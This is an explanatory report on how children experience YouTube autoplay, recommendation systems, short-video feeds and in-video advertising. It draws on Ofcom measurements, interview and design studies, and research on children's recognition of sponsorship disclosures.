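# How children experience autoplay and promoted videos, and why they rarely question recommendations

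## How autoplay, recommendations and promotions reach children

When a child reaches the end of a video on YouTube, the player shows which video comes next, and if a setting called autoplay is on, that video starts without the child choosing it. A recommender, a program that picks and orders the videos a platform offers to a viewer, selects the next video. The same screen lists further suggestions, which YouTube calls Up Next. A child who taps one of these is choosing, but only from videos the recommender picked. TikTok and the Shorts section of YouTube instead present a short-video feed, an endless series of brief videos that a recommender picks one after another and the viewer swipes through.

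These places draw on somewhat different information. YouTube says the current video is the main signal for what to play next, whereas the homepage depends mostly on watch history. If a child strays onto an unusual video, the next suggestion may therefore reflect it, whatever the child normally watches. Autoplay can also continue without any activity from the viewer for 30 minutes on a mobile network and four hours on Wi-Fi, according to YouTube's help page *Autoplay videos*. A viewer can stop it sooner by pressing Cancel at the end of a video.

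### How a recommender ranks videos

YouTube holds billions of videos, too many to examine one by one each time someone finishes watching. Recommenders therefore work in stages. They first gather a manageable set of candidates, then predict how the viewer would respond to each one and rank them using those predictions.

The basic design of YouTube's recommendation system is about a decade old. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020) summarise the published descriptions in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers’ Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*. In 2010 YouTube found related videos by counting how often the same person watched two videos within 24 hours. By 2016 its engineers described using two neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples), one to gather candidate videos and one to rank them.

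The gathering stage now uses technology from chatbots. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that YouTube uses for both long and short videos. The system gives each video a short code computed from its text, images and sound. Videos that people often watch together get similar codes. A language model, the kind of program that normally predicts the next word of a text, then reads a viewer's history as a string of these codes, along with details such as the channel and how much of each video the viewer watched. It outputs codes for videos the viewer seems likely to pick next, and those videos become the candidates.

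The engineers train this model on a very large number of past clicks. Training minimises −r × log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the code of a video that somebody clicked, and r is a hand-made score for how valuable that click was. This leads the model to give higher probabilities to videos that people with similar histories opened.

At the ranking stage, the program has fewer videos to process and can process each in more detail. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), an engineering paper on a related coding scheme, lists three inputs for a ranker in live use: the candidate video, the video now playing and the viewer's watch history. The scheme's developers judged it by a measure they call "satisfied engagement", which rose by 0.80% on the page where people watch videos. The gain is small, but it was an improvement to a system already in production.

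YouTube says its ranker is designed to predict whether viewers will choose a recommended video, how long they will watch it, and whether they will enjoy it. YouTube infers enjoyment from likes, dislikes and surveys. It describes the recommender's goals as helping each viewer find videos they want to watch and maximising long-term satisfaction. Surveys can correct for videos that adults watched but regretted. A four-year-old is unlikely to fill in a survey, so for the youngest viewers the recommender may rely mostly on what they tapped and how long they watched.

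YouTube does not publish the formula that combines these signals, a gap that Alvarado and colleagues also noted. The following example is therefore invented, and much simpler than any real system. Suppose a child has just finished a video, the recommender has three candidates, and

score = chance the child keeps watching × minutes watched.

| Invented candidate | Chance the child keeps watching | Minutes watched | Score |
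|---|---|---|---|
| A craft video | 0.10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| A familiar gamer | 0.30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| A strange clip | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 |

The strange clip plays because it has the highest score. The child is more likely to stay with the gamer and would leave the clip three times out of four, but in the remaining case they would watch for ten minutes, which is enough to put the clip first. The clip would still rank first unless the chance of staying fell below 18%. The score doesn't measure whether a clip suits a child, so a frightening clip and a harmless one would score the same if children watched them for equally long.

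Real platforms do take suitability into account, mostly in other ways. YouTube reduces recommendations of "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its Community Guidelines. Those guidelines apply to the whole platform, so a video can comply with them and still upset a six-year-old. For teenagers, YouTube also limits repeated recommendations of videos on certain topics, including comparing physical features and idealising weight. The children's versions of YouTube go further by narrowing the pool of videos before ranking them, but the order of the remaining videos still depends on predictions about the viewer.

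### Three things called "promotion"

Writers on this subject use the word "promotion" for different things, which causes confusion. In early interview research with children, "video promotion" meant recommendations, the videos a platform shows a child beside or after another video. The recommender chooses these videos, and nobody has to pay for them to appear.

A paid advertisement runs in a slot that a company has bought from the platform. YouTube turns off personalised advertisements for everyone under 18 and bars further categories of advertisement for younger children, including dating, weight loss and politics. Children still see other advertisements, and on videos for children a short notice, or "bumper", may mark where each one starts and stops. YouTube tells parents that YouTube Kids, its separate app for children, also carries paid advertisements unless the family pays for a Premium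 subscription.

Creators can also promote products inside their own videos. In sponsored content, a company pays the creator or sends free products, and the creator shows or praises them. Creators may also promote their own merchandise. The rules depend on which version of YouTube the child is using. Tubefilter (2021), a trade news site, reported that YouTube Kids had never allowed sponsored videos and would start removing "overly commercial" ones, such as videos that only focus on product packaging. But YouTube does show videos with a declared paid product placement or endorsement in the supervised accounts that parents can set up on the main site.

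Any of these three kinds of promotion can make a child want a product. *Children's Media Lives*, a long-running interview study for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes Keeley (a pseudonym), a ten-year-old in Northern Ireland who wanted products from the cosmetics brands Charlotte Tilbury and Drunk Elephant. She had seen them on YouTube, and her older sisters had them. A single viewing can also combine all three kinds of promotion, such as when the recommender picks a toy review, an advertisement runs before it, and the toy's maker has paid the reviewer.

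### The settings in which children watch

The main YouTube site requires users to be at least 13, or the minimum age in their country. Younger children may use it through a supervised account, managed by a parent, that limits which videos they can watch. YouTube Kids has an even smaller selection. The table below shows the current arrangements.

| Version | Meant for | Videos available | Autoplay |
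|---|---|---|---|
| Main YouTube, teenager's account | Ages 13 to 17 | All except age-restricted videos | Off at first; the teenager can turn it on unless a supervising parent has disabled it |
| Supervised kid account | Under 13 | One of three levels, from "Explore" to "Most of YouTube" | Off at first; a parent can lock it off |
| YouTube Kids | Ages 12 and under | One of three age levels (4 and under, 5 to 8, 9 to 12), or only what a parent approves | Off at first; the child can turn it on unless a parent has disabled it |

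Most of these defaults date from August 2021, when YouTube turned autoplay off by default for teenagers and added an autoplay option to YouTube Kids, also off by default, according to Tubefilter. Children in earlier studies had different settings. The entry for supervised accounts relies on an archived YouTube help page that lists autoplay as off by default. YouTube's current instructions cover how parents can lock autoplay off, but not the default setting. They also cover a daily limit on the Shorts feed, which parents have been able to set to zero since March 2026.

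When autoplay is on in YouTube Kids, the app plays "another related video based on your child's viewing history". Autoplay stays on until somebody turns it off. Parents can pause the watch history so that new viewing no longer affects recommendations. They can also turn off search, which limits the child to a smaller set of videos and channels that YouTube Kids has verified.

All of this depends on which account is in use, so a seven-year-old who picks up a parent's phone gets the parent's recommendations and autoplay setting. The problem is familiar enough on shared televisions that YouTube offers a four-digit code to stop children from watching while signed out or opening older household members' accounts.

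TikTok also has a minimum age of 13. A separate autoplay setting matters less there because each swipe in a short-video feed brings up a video that the recommender has already picked. Children choose when to swipe but have little say in what comes next.

The "made for kids" label applies across these versions of YouTube and is easy to misread. Creators must use it if children are a video's main audience, or if the video is aimed at children through its subject, characters, toys or games. YouTube's *Watching "made for kids" content* links the label to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a US law on the collection of children's data. On these videos, YouTube turns off comments, notifications, personalised advertising and other features, including "autoplay on home", but its list of disabled features does not include autoplay from one video to the next.

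The "made for kids" label does not guarantee quality, and YouTube states that it does not automatically consider labelled videos appropriate for children. Creators apply the label themselves, and YouTube overrides them only in cases of error or abuse, according to its *Frequently asked questions about “made for kids”*. Labelled videos do not automatically enter the YouTube Kids app, which selects videos using filters, user feedback and human reviewers. However, YouTube is more likely to recommend a labelled video alongside other children's videos. Children also watch many videos that don't have the label. A Minecraft video with adult humour could count as "general audience", as could a family's video diary of a day at an amusement park.

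### How many children use these services

The best recent figures come from tracking software on children's own devices. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) followed 701 UK children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. In that time, 93% of the children opened YouTube, and those who did averaged 52 minutes a day on it, including days they didn't use it.

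| Age | Opened YouTube in a month | Minutes a day on YouTube, among its users | Opened TikTok in a month | Minutes a day on TikTok, among its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 91% | 75 | 43% | 14 |
| 10–12 | 94% | 49 | 69% | 23 |
| 13–14 | 95% | 37 | 80% | 34 |
| 15–17 | 97% | 89 | 79% | 58 |

The YouTube columns include YouTube Kids. The figures for ages 15 to 17 come from a different panel, so the jump in YouTube viewing after 14 may partly reflect a change of method. The pattern is clearer among the younger groups, where time on YouTube falls with age while TikTok gains both users and minutes. Individual use varies widely around the averages. The heaviest quarter of YouTube's users aged 8 to 14 spent 2 hours 38 minutes a day on it, and the lightest quarter spent about one minute.

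Viewing on television sets would add to these totals. According to data Ofcom cites from Barb, the UK's television audience measurement body, children aged 8 and 9 watched YouTube on a TV set for 39 minutes a day in 2025, and those aged 15 to 17 watched for 18 minutes.

Surveys show fewer children using video services than tracking does. In the research behind Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), 63% of children aged 8 to 12 said they had used the main YouTube service and 45% TikTok. Tracking software recorded 90% and 59% for the same age group. The software's totals are inflated because it counts any visit longer than a second, including accidental ones. Children in surveys forget things and may not mention services they are too young for, so the share who actually watch probably lies between the two.

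Evidence on younger children is more limited. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 65% of parents of children aged six months to two years say their child goes online, though going online includes more than watching videos. Advanced Television (2026) published US figures from Precisify, a company that serves advertisers, in which YouTube reached 67% of children aged 2 to 5, 78% of those aged 6 to 9 and 80% of those aged 10 to 12. Because Precisify has a commercial interest in large audiences, its figures deserve less weight than Ofcom's.

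The effect of autoplay defaults depends more on which YouTube service children use than on how many use YouTube overall. In a month, 90% of UK children aged 8 to 12 opened the main YouTube service and only 14% opened YouTube Kids. Ofcom could not establish how many of those on the main service were using supervised accounts, so the share of them who start with autoplay off is unknown.

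## What children say and do when the next video starts

Noticing autoplay, choosing to follow it and being able to stop it are different abilities, and a child may have one without the others. A nine-year-old may explain correctly that YouTube plays another video by itself but not know where the switch is. A four-year-old who has never heard the word "autoplay" may put the tablet down without fuss once the videos end. Stopping can mean pressing Cancel before the next video, picking something else, turning the setting off, or putting the device away. Most research with children covers only some of these.

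### Noticing that a video has started by itself

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *‘I make up a silly name’*, asked 29 UK children aged 6 to 10 about three stories featuring Bertie, a cartoon koala. Bertie is eight, likes playing on tablets and is not always sure what to do when something unusual happens. In the first story, a recommended video appeared after one he had been watching. The researchers wanted to know whether children would connect the recommendation with the videos Bertie had watched or the games he liked.

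The children met in 12 focus groups of two to four in the summer of 2018. Each child picked a soft toy and spoke as a character in Bertie's life, such as a parent or teacher, which made answering easier for quiet children. The researchers avoided words like "dangerous" and "suspicious", which could have hinted that Bertie was in trouble.

Seven of the 12 groups explained the new video as autoplay. Some children thought the computer was trying to "save your time". Three groups connected the video with recommendations based on what Bertie had watched, and three said that YouTubers were trying to make money. At least one group gave more than one explanation.

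Even the better-informed children could not explain recommendations in much detail. In one group of ten-year-olds, a child said the platform had recommended the video, and another suggested that Bertie had watched others like it. When the researcher asked how they knew, the answer was "not sure". A seven-year-old was suspicious of a video that "just pops up" and wondered whether somebody was trying to hack Bertie. Children in several groups used "hacking" for almost anything they had not asked for on a screen, and many of the younger ones could not say what it meant.

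Zhao and colleagues counted the autoplay answer as a missed risk because children who gave it did not ask how the platform chose that video. This seems a little harsh. "Autoplay" correctly explains why a video started. It leaves out the recommender, which chose the video, but an eight-year-old might reasonably think they had answered the question. These children had noticed autoplay, but the study gives much weaker evidence that they had noticed the platform was selecting the videos.

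The results also come from groups, and one confident child in a group of three can answer for everyone. Of the 29 children, 18 were nine or ten and only five were six or seven, so the study provides little evidence about the youngest viewers.

Three years later, researchers from the same team watched children use YouTube itself. For *‘Don’t make assumptions about me!’*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 48 UK children aged 7 to 13 individually, nearly all online. The children brought the device they used most. They showed the researchers how they found a favourite video, how they searched for a topic and, after waiting for a video to finish, how they would decide what to watch next. The researchers recorded the screens and asked about features such as autoplay as they came up. Later in each interview, they asked what the children thought YouTube did with their data, and why.

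In these interviews, 35 of the 48 children knew what autoplay was and said they often came across it. The researchers found no strong differences by age or gender in what children understood. The lack of a strong age difference is surprising in a sample that runs from primary school to the early teens, but only four children were seven and only three were thirteen, so the study could have missed anything short of a large difference.

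### Following it or picking something else

Wang and colleagues also asked what children usually did once a video had ended. The table gives the answers that bear on autoplay.

| What children said | Children, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| They knew what autoplay was | 35 |
| They normally paid it no attention and let the next video start | 29 |
| They were more likely to pick from the list beside the video | 25 |
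| They would follow autoplay only within a series they were watching | 23 |
| They knew how to turn autoplay off | 11 |

The three answers about habits add up to 77, but there were only 48 children, so many gave more than one answer. At least six must have said both that they let autoplay run and that they were more likely to pick from the list. Both can be true, since a child may let videos run while drawing or eating and choose carefully at other times. The answers therefore don't divide the children into passive and active groups, or show that 60% of them follow autoplay whenever it appears. The counts measure what children said they tended to do, not how often they did it.

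Children who followed autoplay within a series had a clear idea of what they wanted. One explained that it made sense to let the next video play because it would come from the same series. If the recommender does pick the next episode, autoplay saves the child a tap and plays the video they wanted. Of the 48 children, 41 said they started on YouTube by searching, so autoplay started only after they had watched something they had looked for.

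In the koala story, the children advised Bertie on the same situation before saying what they would do themselves. Nine of the 12 groups suggested that he play the video and see what it was like. Half suggested that he tell his parents, so at least three groups recommended both. When the researchers asked what the children would do in his place, few groups mentioned parents, and all but one said they would play the video and judge it on their own.

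The same children were much more careful in the other two stories. In one, a pop-up in a game asked Bertie for personal information, and every group said they would close or delete the app or tell someone. In the other, apps passed data about him to outside companies, and all the children said they would stop using even their favourite apps. Some of this was probably bravado, since promising to give up a favourite app in a focus group is easier than doing it at home. But if the children had only been saying what adults like to hear, they would have promised to consult a parent about the video too. They apparently did not think an unexpected video called for caution.

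Children played the next video even more readily when they knew the YouTuber. Twelve of the 29 children trusted content from YouTubers they already knew, and a ten-year-old girl said she was "ok with it" because the video came from one of her favourites. Twelve children had found favourite games through promotions in the videos they watched, including a girl who found one when she and a friend saw people playing it on YouTube. But another ten-year-old described "really freaky" videos that sometimes came up in autoplay.

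Children who judge a video by playing it have to watch some of it first, which doesn't help much if the frightening part is at the start. Trying a strange video out of curiosity may also lead to more videos like it.

### Being able to stop

Only 11 of the 48 children in the YouTube interviews knew how to turn autoplay off. Since 29 children let it run, at least 18 of them did so without knowing how to turn it off. These children could still press Cancel, pick another video or walk away, but they could not have weighed up the setting and decided to leave it on.

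The interviews took place in November and December 2021, a few months after YouTube turned autoplay off by default for teenagers. That change would not have affected many of these children, since 22 of them did not sign in to YouTube and seven used a parent's account.

To find out whether autoplay keeps children watching or whether they would have carried on anyway, researchers have to change the player and keep everything else the same, because interviews cannot settle the question. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues at the University of Washington did this in 2018 with an app they built called Coco's Videos. According to Meevee's *Can giving children more control reduce screen-time battles?*, a post on a company blog, 24 families with children aged three to five used the app at home over three weeks. Before watching, children chose how long to watch and what to do afterwards, such as reading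 a book or playing outside. They put together a playlist of YouTube videos to fill the time.

The versions of the app differed in what happened when the playlist ended:

- In the neutral version, the app reminded the child of the plan. The child could stop or start a new playlist.
- In the lock-out version, the app stopped working for three minutes. The University of Washington describes the lock a little differently, as a limit of one video per session.
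- In the autoplay version, related videos started immediately.

Every family tried each version, so the comparison does not depend on some families being stricter than others. Hiniker described the results in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation*. When the playlist ended on schedule, children regularly put the tablet away themselves, although they knew they could have watched more. They often told their parents that they had finished and what they were going to do next. When new videos started automatically, children kept watching. They were less likely to turn the tablet off or talk about their next activity, and their parents were more likely to have to step in.

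In both cases, the children had access to the same videos and had made a plan, and the University of Washington notes that they kept watching in spite of it. A preschooler who can't stop when the next video begins may therefore be able to stop a few seconds earlier, when the screen is still. Julie Kientz, one of the researchers, said, "As soon as the next one starts, it's so much harder to stop." Parents also complained about autoplay.

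Meevee reports that the neutral and lock-out versions performed about equally well, while autoplay lengthened viewing. The first finding is more useful to parents because it suggests that a clear ending and a reminder can work as well as a forced stop, at least for children who have made a plan.

Hiniker's article reports the direction of these effects without figures, so it supports the claim that autoplay makes stopping harder but doesn't show how much harder. The sample was also small, at twenty-four families, and the children made a plan before watching, which YouTube does not require. Autoplay might matter less to a child without a plan, or it might matter more. The experiment is still the best evidence here on stopping, because the researchers changed the player and observed what children did.

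Adults have similar trouble. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 120 US users and found that autoplay and recommendations mostly weakened their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. In separate design sessions, people preferred more control when they had a specific purpose in mind. Although the study was not about children, its findings fit the seven-to-thirteen-year-olds who began with a search and wanted autoplay only for the next episode of a series. The findings also make it harder to attribute the preschoolers' difficulty to immaturity alone.

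### Swiping through a feed

Swiping through TikTok, YouTube Shorts or Instagram Reels may feel more like choosing than autoplay does, because the child has to swipe for each video. But unlike a playlist, the feed doesn't end.

Recent accounts of feeds come mostly from older children. For the 2026 wave of Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives*, researchers interviewed 17 young people aged 9 to 18 between November 2025 and March 2026. Fifteen of them also kept a two-week media diary, shared screen-time records from their devices and were interviewed again. This let the researchers compare what children said about their viewing with the device records.

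Keeley, the ten-year-old who wanted cosmetics she had seen on YouTube, first said that she normally watched Shorts for about ten minutes at a time. Before her second interview she checked her screen time and was shocked to see six hours. Both figures could be right, since 36 ten-minute visits would fill six hours, but she had plainly not been adding them up. Ofcom describes the six hours in one place as time on Shorts and in another as time on her tablet, mostly on YouTube, Roblox and Snapchat, so her total for Shorts alone may be lower. Explaining how it happened, she said "you just scroll", and then it was "let's go, let's go, let's go".

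Niamh, who is 16, said she would open TikTok in bed, meaning to go for a run in half an hour, and then stay there until dinner. Her phone recorded more than nine hours of TikTok on one day, mostly between midnight and 5am, though she thinks she fell asleep with the app open. Screen-time records can therefore overstate viewing, because they include time when the app is playing but the user is asleep.

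Several of the older children had tried to limit their social media use. Ben, 18, gets a notification after 30 minutes of uninterrupted TikTok and usually scrolls past it. Taylor, 17, uses an app called Opal that blocks social media after a set time, but she often overrides her limits and gets irritated when it blocks her during school holidays. Amira, 15, no longer has TikTok or Instagram on her phone. She finds them boring and doesn't want to become addicted.

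Ben, who is 18, gets his reminder notification in the middle of his TikTok feed, when the next video is a swipe away. The reminder message that helped preschoolers put Coco's Videos away appeared at the end of a playlist they had made, when nothing else was playing. Ben and a four-year-old with a picture-book plan differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that a reminder works better when the videos have stopped.

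Children differ in how much they notice about recommendations in feeds as well. Caleb, who is nine, spoke of "the algorithm that's popping up all my recommendations", and Niamh knew that her likes and reposts brought her more of the same. Others had trouble saying what they had watched. Billy, ten, called it "random stuff", and Angus, 13, said "I don't really know what I'm getting". Ofcom takes this vagueness as a sign of more passive viewing. The children may also have been vague because a hundred unrelated clips are hard to describe, as most adults would find if asked about their own feeds.

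A small Turkish study asked children more directly how they chose what to watch online. For *Algoritmalar, Çocukluk ve Dijital Kültür*, Dudu Karaman (2026) interviewed three girls and three boys in the town of Gümüşhane. The paper gives their ages as 12 to 15 in one place and 10 to 15 in another. The questions covered online content in general, not just autoplay.

The children mostly said they made their own decisions, and several described skipping recommendations that didn't interest them. Some of the same children said algorithms steered them or kept them online for longer. One said they chose the video they wanted from whatever appeared, but that these videos were usually interesting enough that they didn't need to look for others. Dudu Karaman calls this an illusion of autonomy. That claim goes further than six interviews can support, because the children were still choosing, even if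 from a short list, and they did reject some recommendations. The child's remark does show how a person can make every choice themselves and still rarely see anything the recommender didn't pick.

### What children like and dislike about it

Many children are pleased that videos keep coming. In the koala groups, some said autoplay made it easier to watch. Of the 48 children in the YouTube interviews, 38 described their experience of the site as positive and none as negative, although a few of the remaining ten had seen "weird" videos. The question covered the whole site, so the result can't be credited to autoplay, but whatever annoyed these children about autoplay had not put them off YouTube.

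Older children like feeds that match their interests. Niamh saw videos of the country singer Zach Bryan, reposted one because she wanted to go to a concert, and ended up getting tickets. She thought it was "pretty cool" that her likes and reposts brought more of these videos. Amira likes Korean dramas and found that her recommendations filled up with others she enjoyed. Ben, who has taken part in the research since he was eight, already understood personalisation at that age. He explained that he used Netflix's "top picks" because they were based on what he already watched.

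Children also use feeds to rest. Most of the children in the Ofcom interviews who used social media described it as a way to "chill" after school or at the weekend, and not having to search is part of the appeal. Niamh enjoyed TikTok because it relaxed her, but she said this also made it hard to leave, which is why she missed the run.

The complaints are mostly about time and repetition. Several young people in the UK regretted how long they had spent scrolling. Ben thought his screen time was "a bit embarrassing", and Keeley said she could have been colouring, playing a board game or spending time with her family. Zak, 15, preferred films because watching one felt like more of an active choice. In Gümüşhane, the main criticism was that algorithms kept suggesting the same things. One child got so bored that they switched to different content.

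These complaints conflict, because a recommender that matched a child's interests more closely would be less boring but probably harder to leave, while a repetitive one would at least give the child a reason to stop. One of the Turkish children said that most recommendations could be boring, but also reported losing track of time because algorithms kept finding interesting things.

Children can dislike losing hours to videos and still not want the videos taken away. When the Ofcom researchers asked young people about Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, most opposed a similar ban in the UK, and those in favour tended to be older. Keeley, who was very unhappy about her six hours, felt sorry for the Australian children. "Like, it's YouTube," she said. "Like, what else are you gonna do all day?"

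## Advertising inside videos and whether children notice it

Children notice advertising far more easily when it interrupts a video than when it is part of the video, like a can of drink on a creator's desk. Noticing is only one part of advertising literacy, which also includes understanding what advertising is for and judging it critically. A child who taps "skip ad" has recognised an advertisement but may not know who paid for it or why.

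### From the skip button to the toy

Advertisements that play before a video are the easiest kind to spot, because they have a skip button and a coloured progress line and delay the video the child wanted. Children aged 8 to 12 generally recognise these "pre-roll" advertisements, according to *Children and advertising*, a guide from the Canadian media-literacy organisation MediaSmarts.

A labelled sponsorship takes more work for a child to recognise as advertising. The creator keeps talking in the same room and tone, but about a product that a company has paid them to mention. The disclosure may be YouTube's "Includes paid promotion" notice, a spoken sentence or a line in the description under the video. The child has to notice it and know what the words mean.

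Children have much less help recognising advertising when a product appears in a video without a label. Researchers at the University of Connecticut counted the food brands that young children saw while watching YouTube. More than 60% of the appearances were inside the videos themselves, 23% were in preview images and 17% were in advertisements, according to UConn Today's *Despite Ad Bans, Young Children Frequently See Junk Food Promotions on YouTube*. FoodNavigator-USA's *Stealth marketing, real impact* (2025) reported that none of the videos with brands inside them disclosed a sponsorship. Companies may not have paid for every appearance, since an influencer may simply like the product. Google's *Ads and made for kids content* bars food and drink advertisements from videos labelled "made for kids", but that rule applies to advertisers and does not cover products that creators show in their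 videos.

A gamer with their own merchandise might wear a hoodie from their shop for a whole video and mention it once, or not at all. A toy demonstration is even harder to recognize as advertising because the whole video shows someone opening a toy and playing with it, so there is no ordinary content to compare the promotion with. MediaSmarts says most 8-to-12-year-olds don't understand these "unboxing" videos as well as pre-roll advertisements.

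### Are merchandise and toy demonstrations advertising?

European law defines advertising in more than one way. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) contrast two of these definitions in *The DSA's Blind Spot*. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, counts a message as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform to promote it. An older directive covers anything a business puts out to promote the supply of goods or services. With sponsored content, a company pays the creator rather than the platform.

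| Test | Creator's own merchandise | Toy demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody pay the platform to promote it? | Usually not | Usually not |
| Did a company pay the creator or give them something? | No | Only if there was a deal, such as a free toy |
| Is a business trying to promote its goods? | Yes | Yes if the toy's maker arranged it; doubtful if the creator bought the toy |

Merchandise is the simpler case. A creator who shows off their own hoodie is trying to sell it, even though no outside company is involved. TikTok also treats this as commercial, and requires creators who market their own business to select "Your brand" in the disclosure settings, which adds a "Promotional content" label. The purpose test works best here because it identifies what a child would want to know, which is that the person praising the hoodie also profits from it.

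Two toy demonstrations can look identical on screen even though only one is advertising. A video is an advertisement if the manufacturer sent the toy in return for it. A family that bought the toy and filmed it may just be making something children like to watch, even if their video sells as many toys. They might earn money from advertisements around the video, but they would earn that with any toy. If they included a link that paid them a commission on each sale, the video would be an advertisement too.

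Children depend on the creator to tell them a video is sponsored, because the deal happened off screen and they can't detect it by watching more closely. The Children's Advertising Review Unit, a US industry body, has raised concerns that child influencers' unboxing videos did not disclose sponsorship properly, according to *Parenting YouTube Natives*, a study of parents' reactions to such videos. Pre-roll advertisements, which can further blur the line between the advertising and the video, were also a concern in these cases.

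### "They have to say it's advertising"

*Slimy tactics* (Smith, Oates and McLeay, 2023) describes a 2021 study of 41 children aged 9 to 11 at a school in the north of England. In small groups, the children planned YouTube videos to persuade their classmates to buy something. The researchers then interviewed 30 of them with their friends.

These children disliked online advertising. They found it repetitive, irrelevant and hard to escape, and they skipped it when they could. They also thought they were good at recognising it, and they were right about the obvious kinds. All of them could identify a sponsorship that the creator announced aloud.

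They were confident because they thought online advertising always has to be labelled, and they mistakenly concluded that anything without a label was not advertising. One child admitted that an unlabelled advertisement would be hard to spot, but added, "I'm pretty sure they have to say it's advertising." This is a fair summary of the rule, since UK guidance tells influencers to label paid posts, but not everybody follows it.

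A little arithmetic shows how much difference the mistake makes. Suppose that 30 of every 100 videos featuring a product are advertising, and that creators leave the label off 45% of those. These figures are invented. A child who sees no label could then be watching one of the 13.5 unlabelled advertisements or one of the 70 genuine videos:

chance that an unlabelled video is advertising = 13.5 ÷ (13.5 + 70) ≈ 16%

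The child believes there is no chance that an unlabelled video is an advertisement. This matters because the children said advertisements "make things look better than they actually are", and they preferred and paid more attention to videos they thought were genuine. They therefore give an unlabelled promotion the attention they would give an honest opinion, without the suspicion they would apply to an advertisement. When some creators label their promotions, this may even help those who don't, by strengthening children's belief that unlabelled videos are genuine.

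Smith and colleagues did not measure whether the children bought more of the unlabelled products, so the last step, from trust to persuasion, is an inference. The children also had some defences. When a video had no label, they grew suspicious if the praise was excessive or somebody urged them to buy something or click a link. Before spending their own money, they asked themselves whether they really needed the item. Smith argues in her later doctoral thesis, *Exploring Children's Advertising Literacy in the Contemporary Media Environment* (2024), that recognising an advertisement is perhaps only one element of advertising literacy. Still, these defences work best against pushy advertising, and a popular creator quietly enjoying a game would trigger none of them.

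The children found advertising harder to recognise on TikTok than on YouTube. One explained that an advertisement on YouTube visibly interrupts the video, whereas people on TikTok put advertisements into their own videos, "which I don't find that as advertising". The study covered a single school, so it can't show how common these beliefs are across the UK.

### What changes between four and sixteen

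*A qualitative approach to unravel young children's advertising literacy for YouTube advertising* (Loose, Hudders and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 40 children aged 4 to 7 and 35 parents. The children could recognise television commercials and pre-roll advertisements on YouTube, but not influencer marketing. They relied on visible cues and had only a simple idea that advertisements sell things. None of the preschoolers considered whether advertising was right or wrong. Children whose parents restricted media more tightly seemed to know less about advertising, possibly because they had seen less of it.

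Liselot Hudders, one of the researchers, described similar results in *Influencers and Kids*, a Children and Screens podcast episode. Preschoolers recognised a pre-roll advertisement by its yellow line and knew they had to skip it to reach their video, but they couldn't explain what advertising was. Young children also had trouble telling real life from scripted scenes in child influencers' videos. This is a particular problem in toy demonstrations, because a child who thinks the influencer's delight is spontaneous has no reason to look for a sponsor.

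*Understanding the YouTube Generation* (2020) concluded that four- and five-year-olds already had a "proper understanding" of advertising, equally on YouTube and television, but lacked a critical attitude. The previous study found less understanding among preschoolers, but it also did not find them critical of what they saw.

Older children know more about advertising but often aren't looking for it. For *Children's Perceptions of Sponsorship Disclosures in Online Influencer Videos*, Rozendaal, van Reijmersdal and van der Goot (2021) interviewed 38 children aged 10 to 16 in pairs of friends. Each pair watched two real sponsored videos, one with a written disclosure and one with a spoken one, and then talked about them. Most of the children didn't mention the disclosures until the interviewer asked.

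Children noticed disclosures in the description least, because they rarely read descriptions. They also paid little attention to text shown before the video, which they didn't regard as part of it. "Oh you mean that text at the beginning," said a pair of 16-year-old girls, who hadn't read it. Spoken disclosures worked best, especially near the start, since many children leave before the end. Several children said they did homework, ate or put on make-up while watching, which is a good reason to prefer spoken disclosures.

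Children who noticed a disclosure did not always understand it. Many influencers say they made a video "in collaboration with" a brand. Some children, typically older or more educated, knew this meant the YouTuber had received money or free products. Others thought the YouTuber and the brand were helping each other, as children do at school. Two ten-year-olds thought "paid collaboration" meant that the YouTuber had paid the brand. Some children mistook the written disclosure for another advertisement and found it annoying for that reason.

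The children also disagreed about whether they needed disclosures. Some felt that an unannounced sponsorship was a secret attempt to persuade them. Others didn't care. Disclosures can matter less to children who are fond of the creator.

The studies used different children, countries and questions, so their results can't be combined to show how understanding develops with age. They suggest that different ages need different help. A 12-year-old who hears "this company paid me" near the start of a video has a reasonable chance of understanding it. A five-year-old may need somebody to explain what a company wants in return, which a short label is unlikely to do.

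### How much advertising there is

Advertisements inside videos are hard to count for the same reason that children miss them. Wei, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, used AI models and keyword rules to examine 4,208 videos from 56 YouTube channels centred on children. They detected commercial content in 41.4% of the videos, but when they checked the system against human judgments, annotators agreed with only 64% of its commercial labels. If that rate held across the whole sample, and the system missed nothing, the share of commercial videos would be about 27%. Part of the gap arises because the system counted brand mentions that the annotators ignored unless there was an explicit sponsorship.

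Wei and colleagues also found that videos with commercial content got 3.8% fewer views than other videos on the same channel, a small difference that could easily be chance. Viewers may not have noticed the products, or may not have minded them.

Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2026) assembled ChildSafeAds, a collection of 3,360 YouTube videos from 939 channels, for a competition between computer systems (*ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026*). The videos came from SponsorBlock, a browser extension whose users mark sponsored segments so that others can skip them. Every video therefore contains a suspected sponsorship, and the collection can't be used to estimate how common sponsorship is on YouTube. In July 2026, 45.5% of the videos lacked the "Includes paid promotion" notice that creators use to label sponsorship.

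A video without a notice can still disclose its advertising if the creator names the sponsor aloud. An AI model labelled 515 of the videos, or 15%, as having no disclosure in the notice, the transcript or the description, and 868, or 26%, as having a disclosure that might be unclear to the audience. The model processed only text, so it may have missed disclosures that appeared only on screen.

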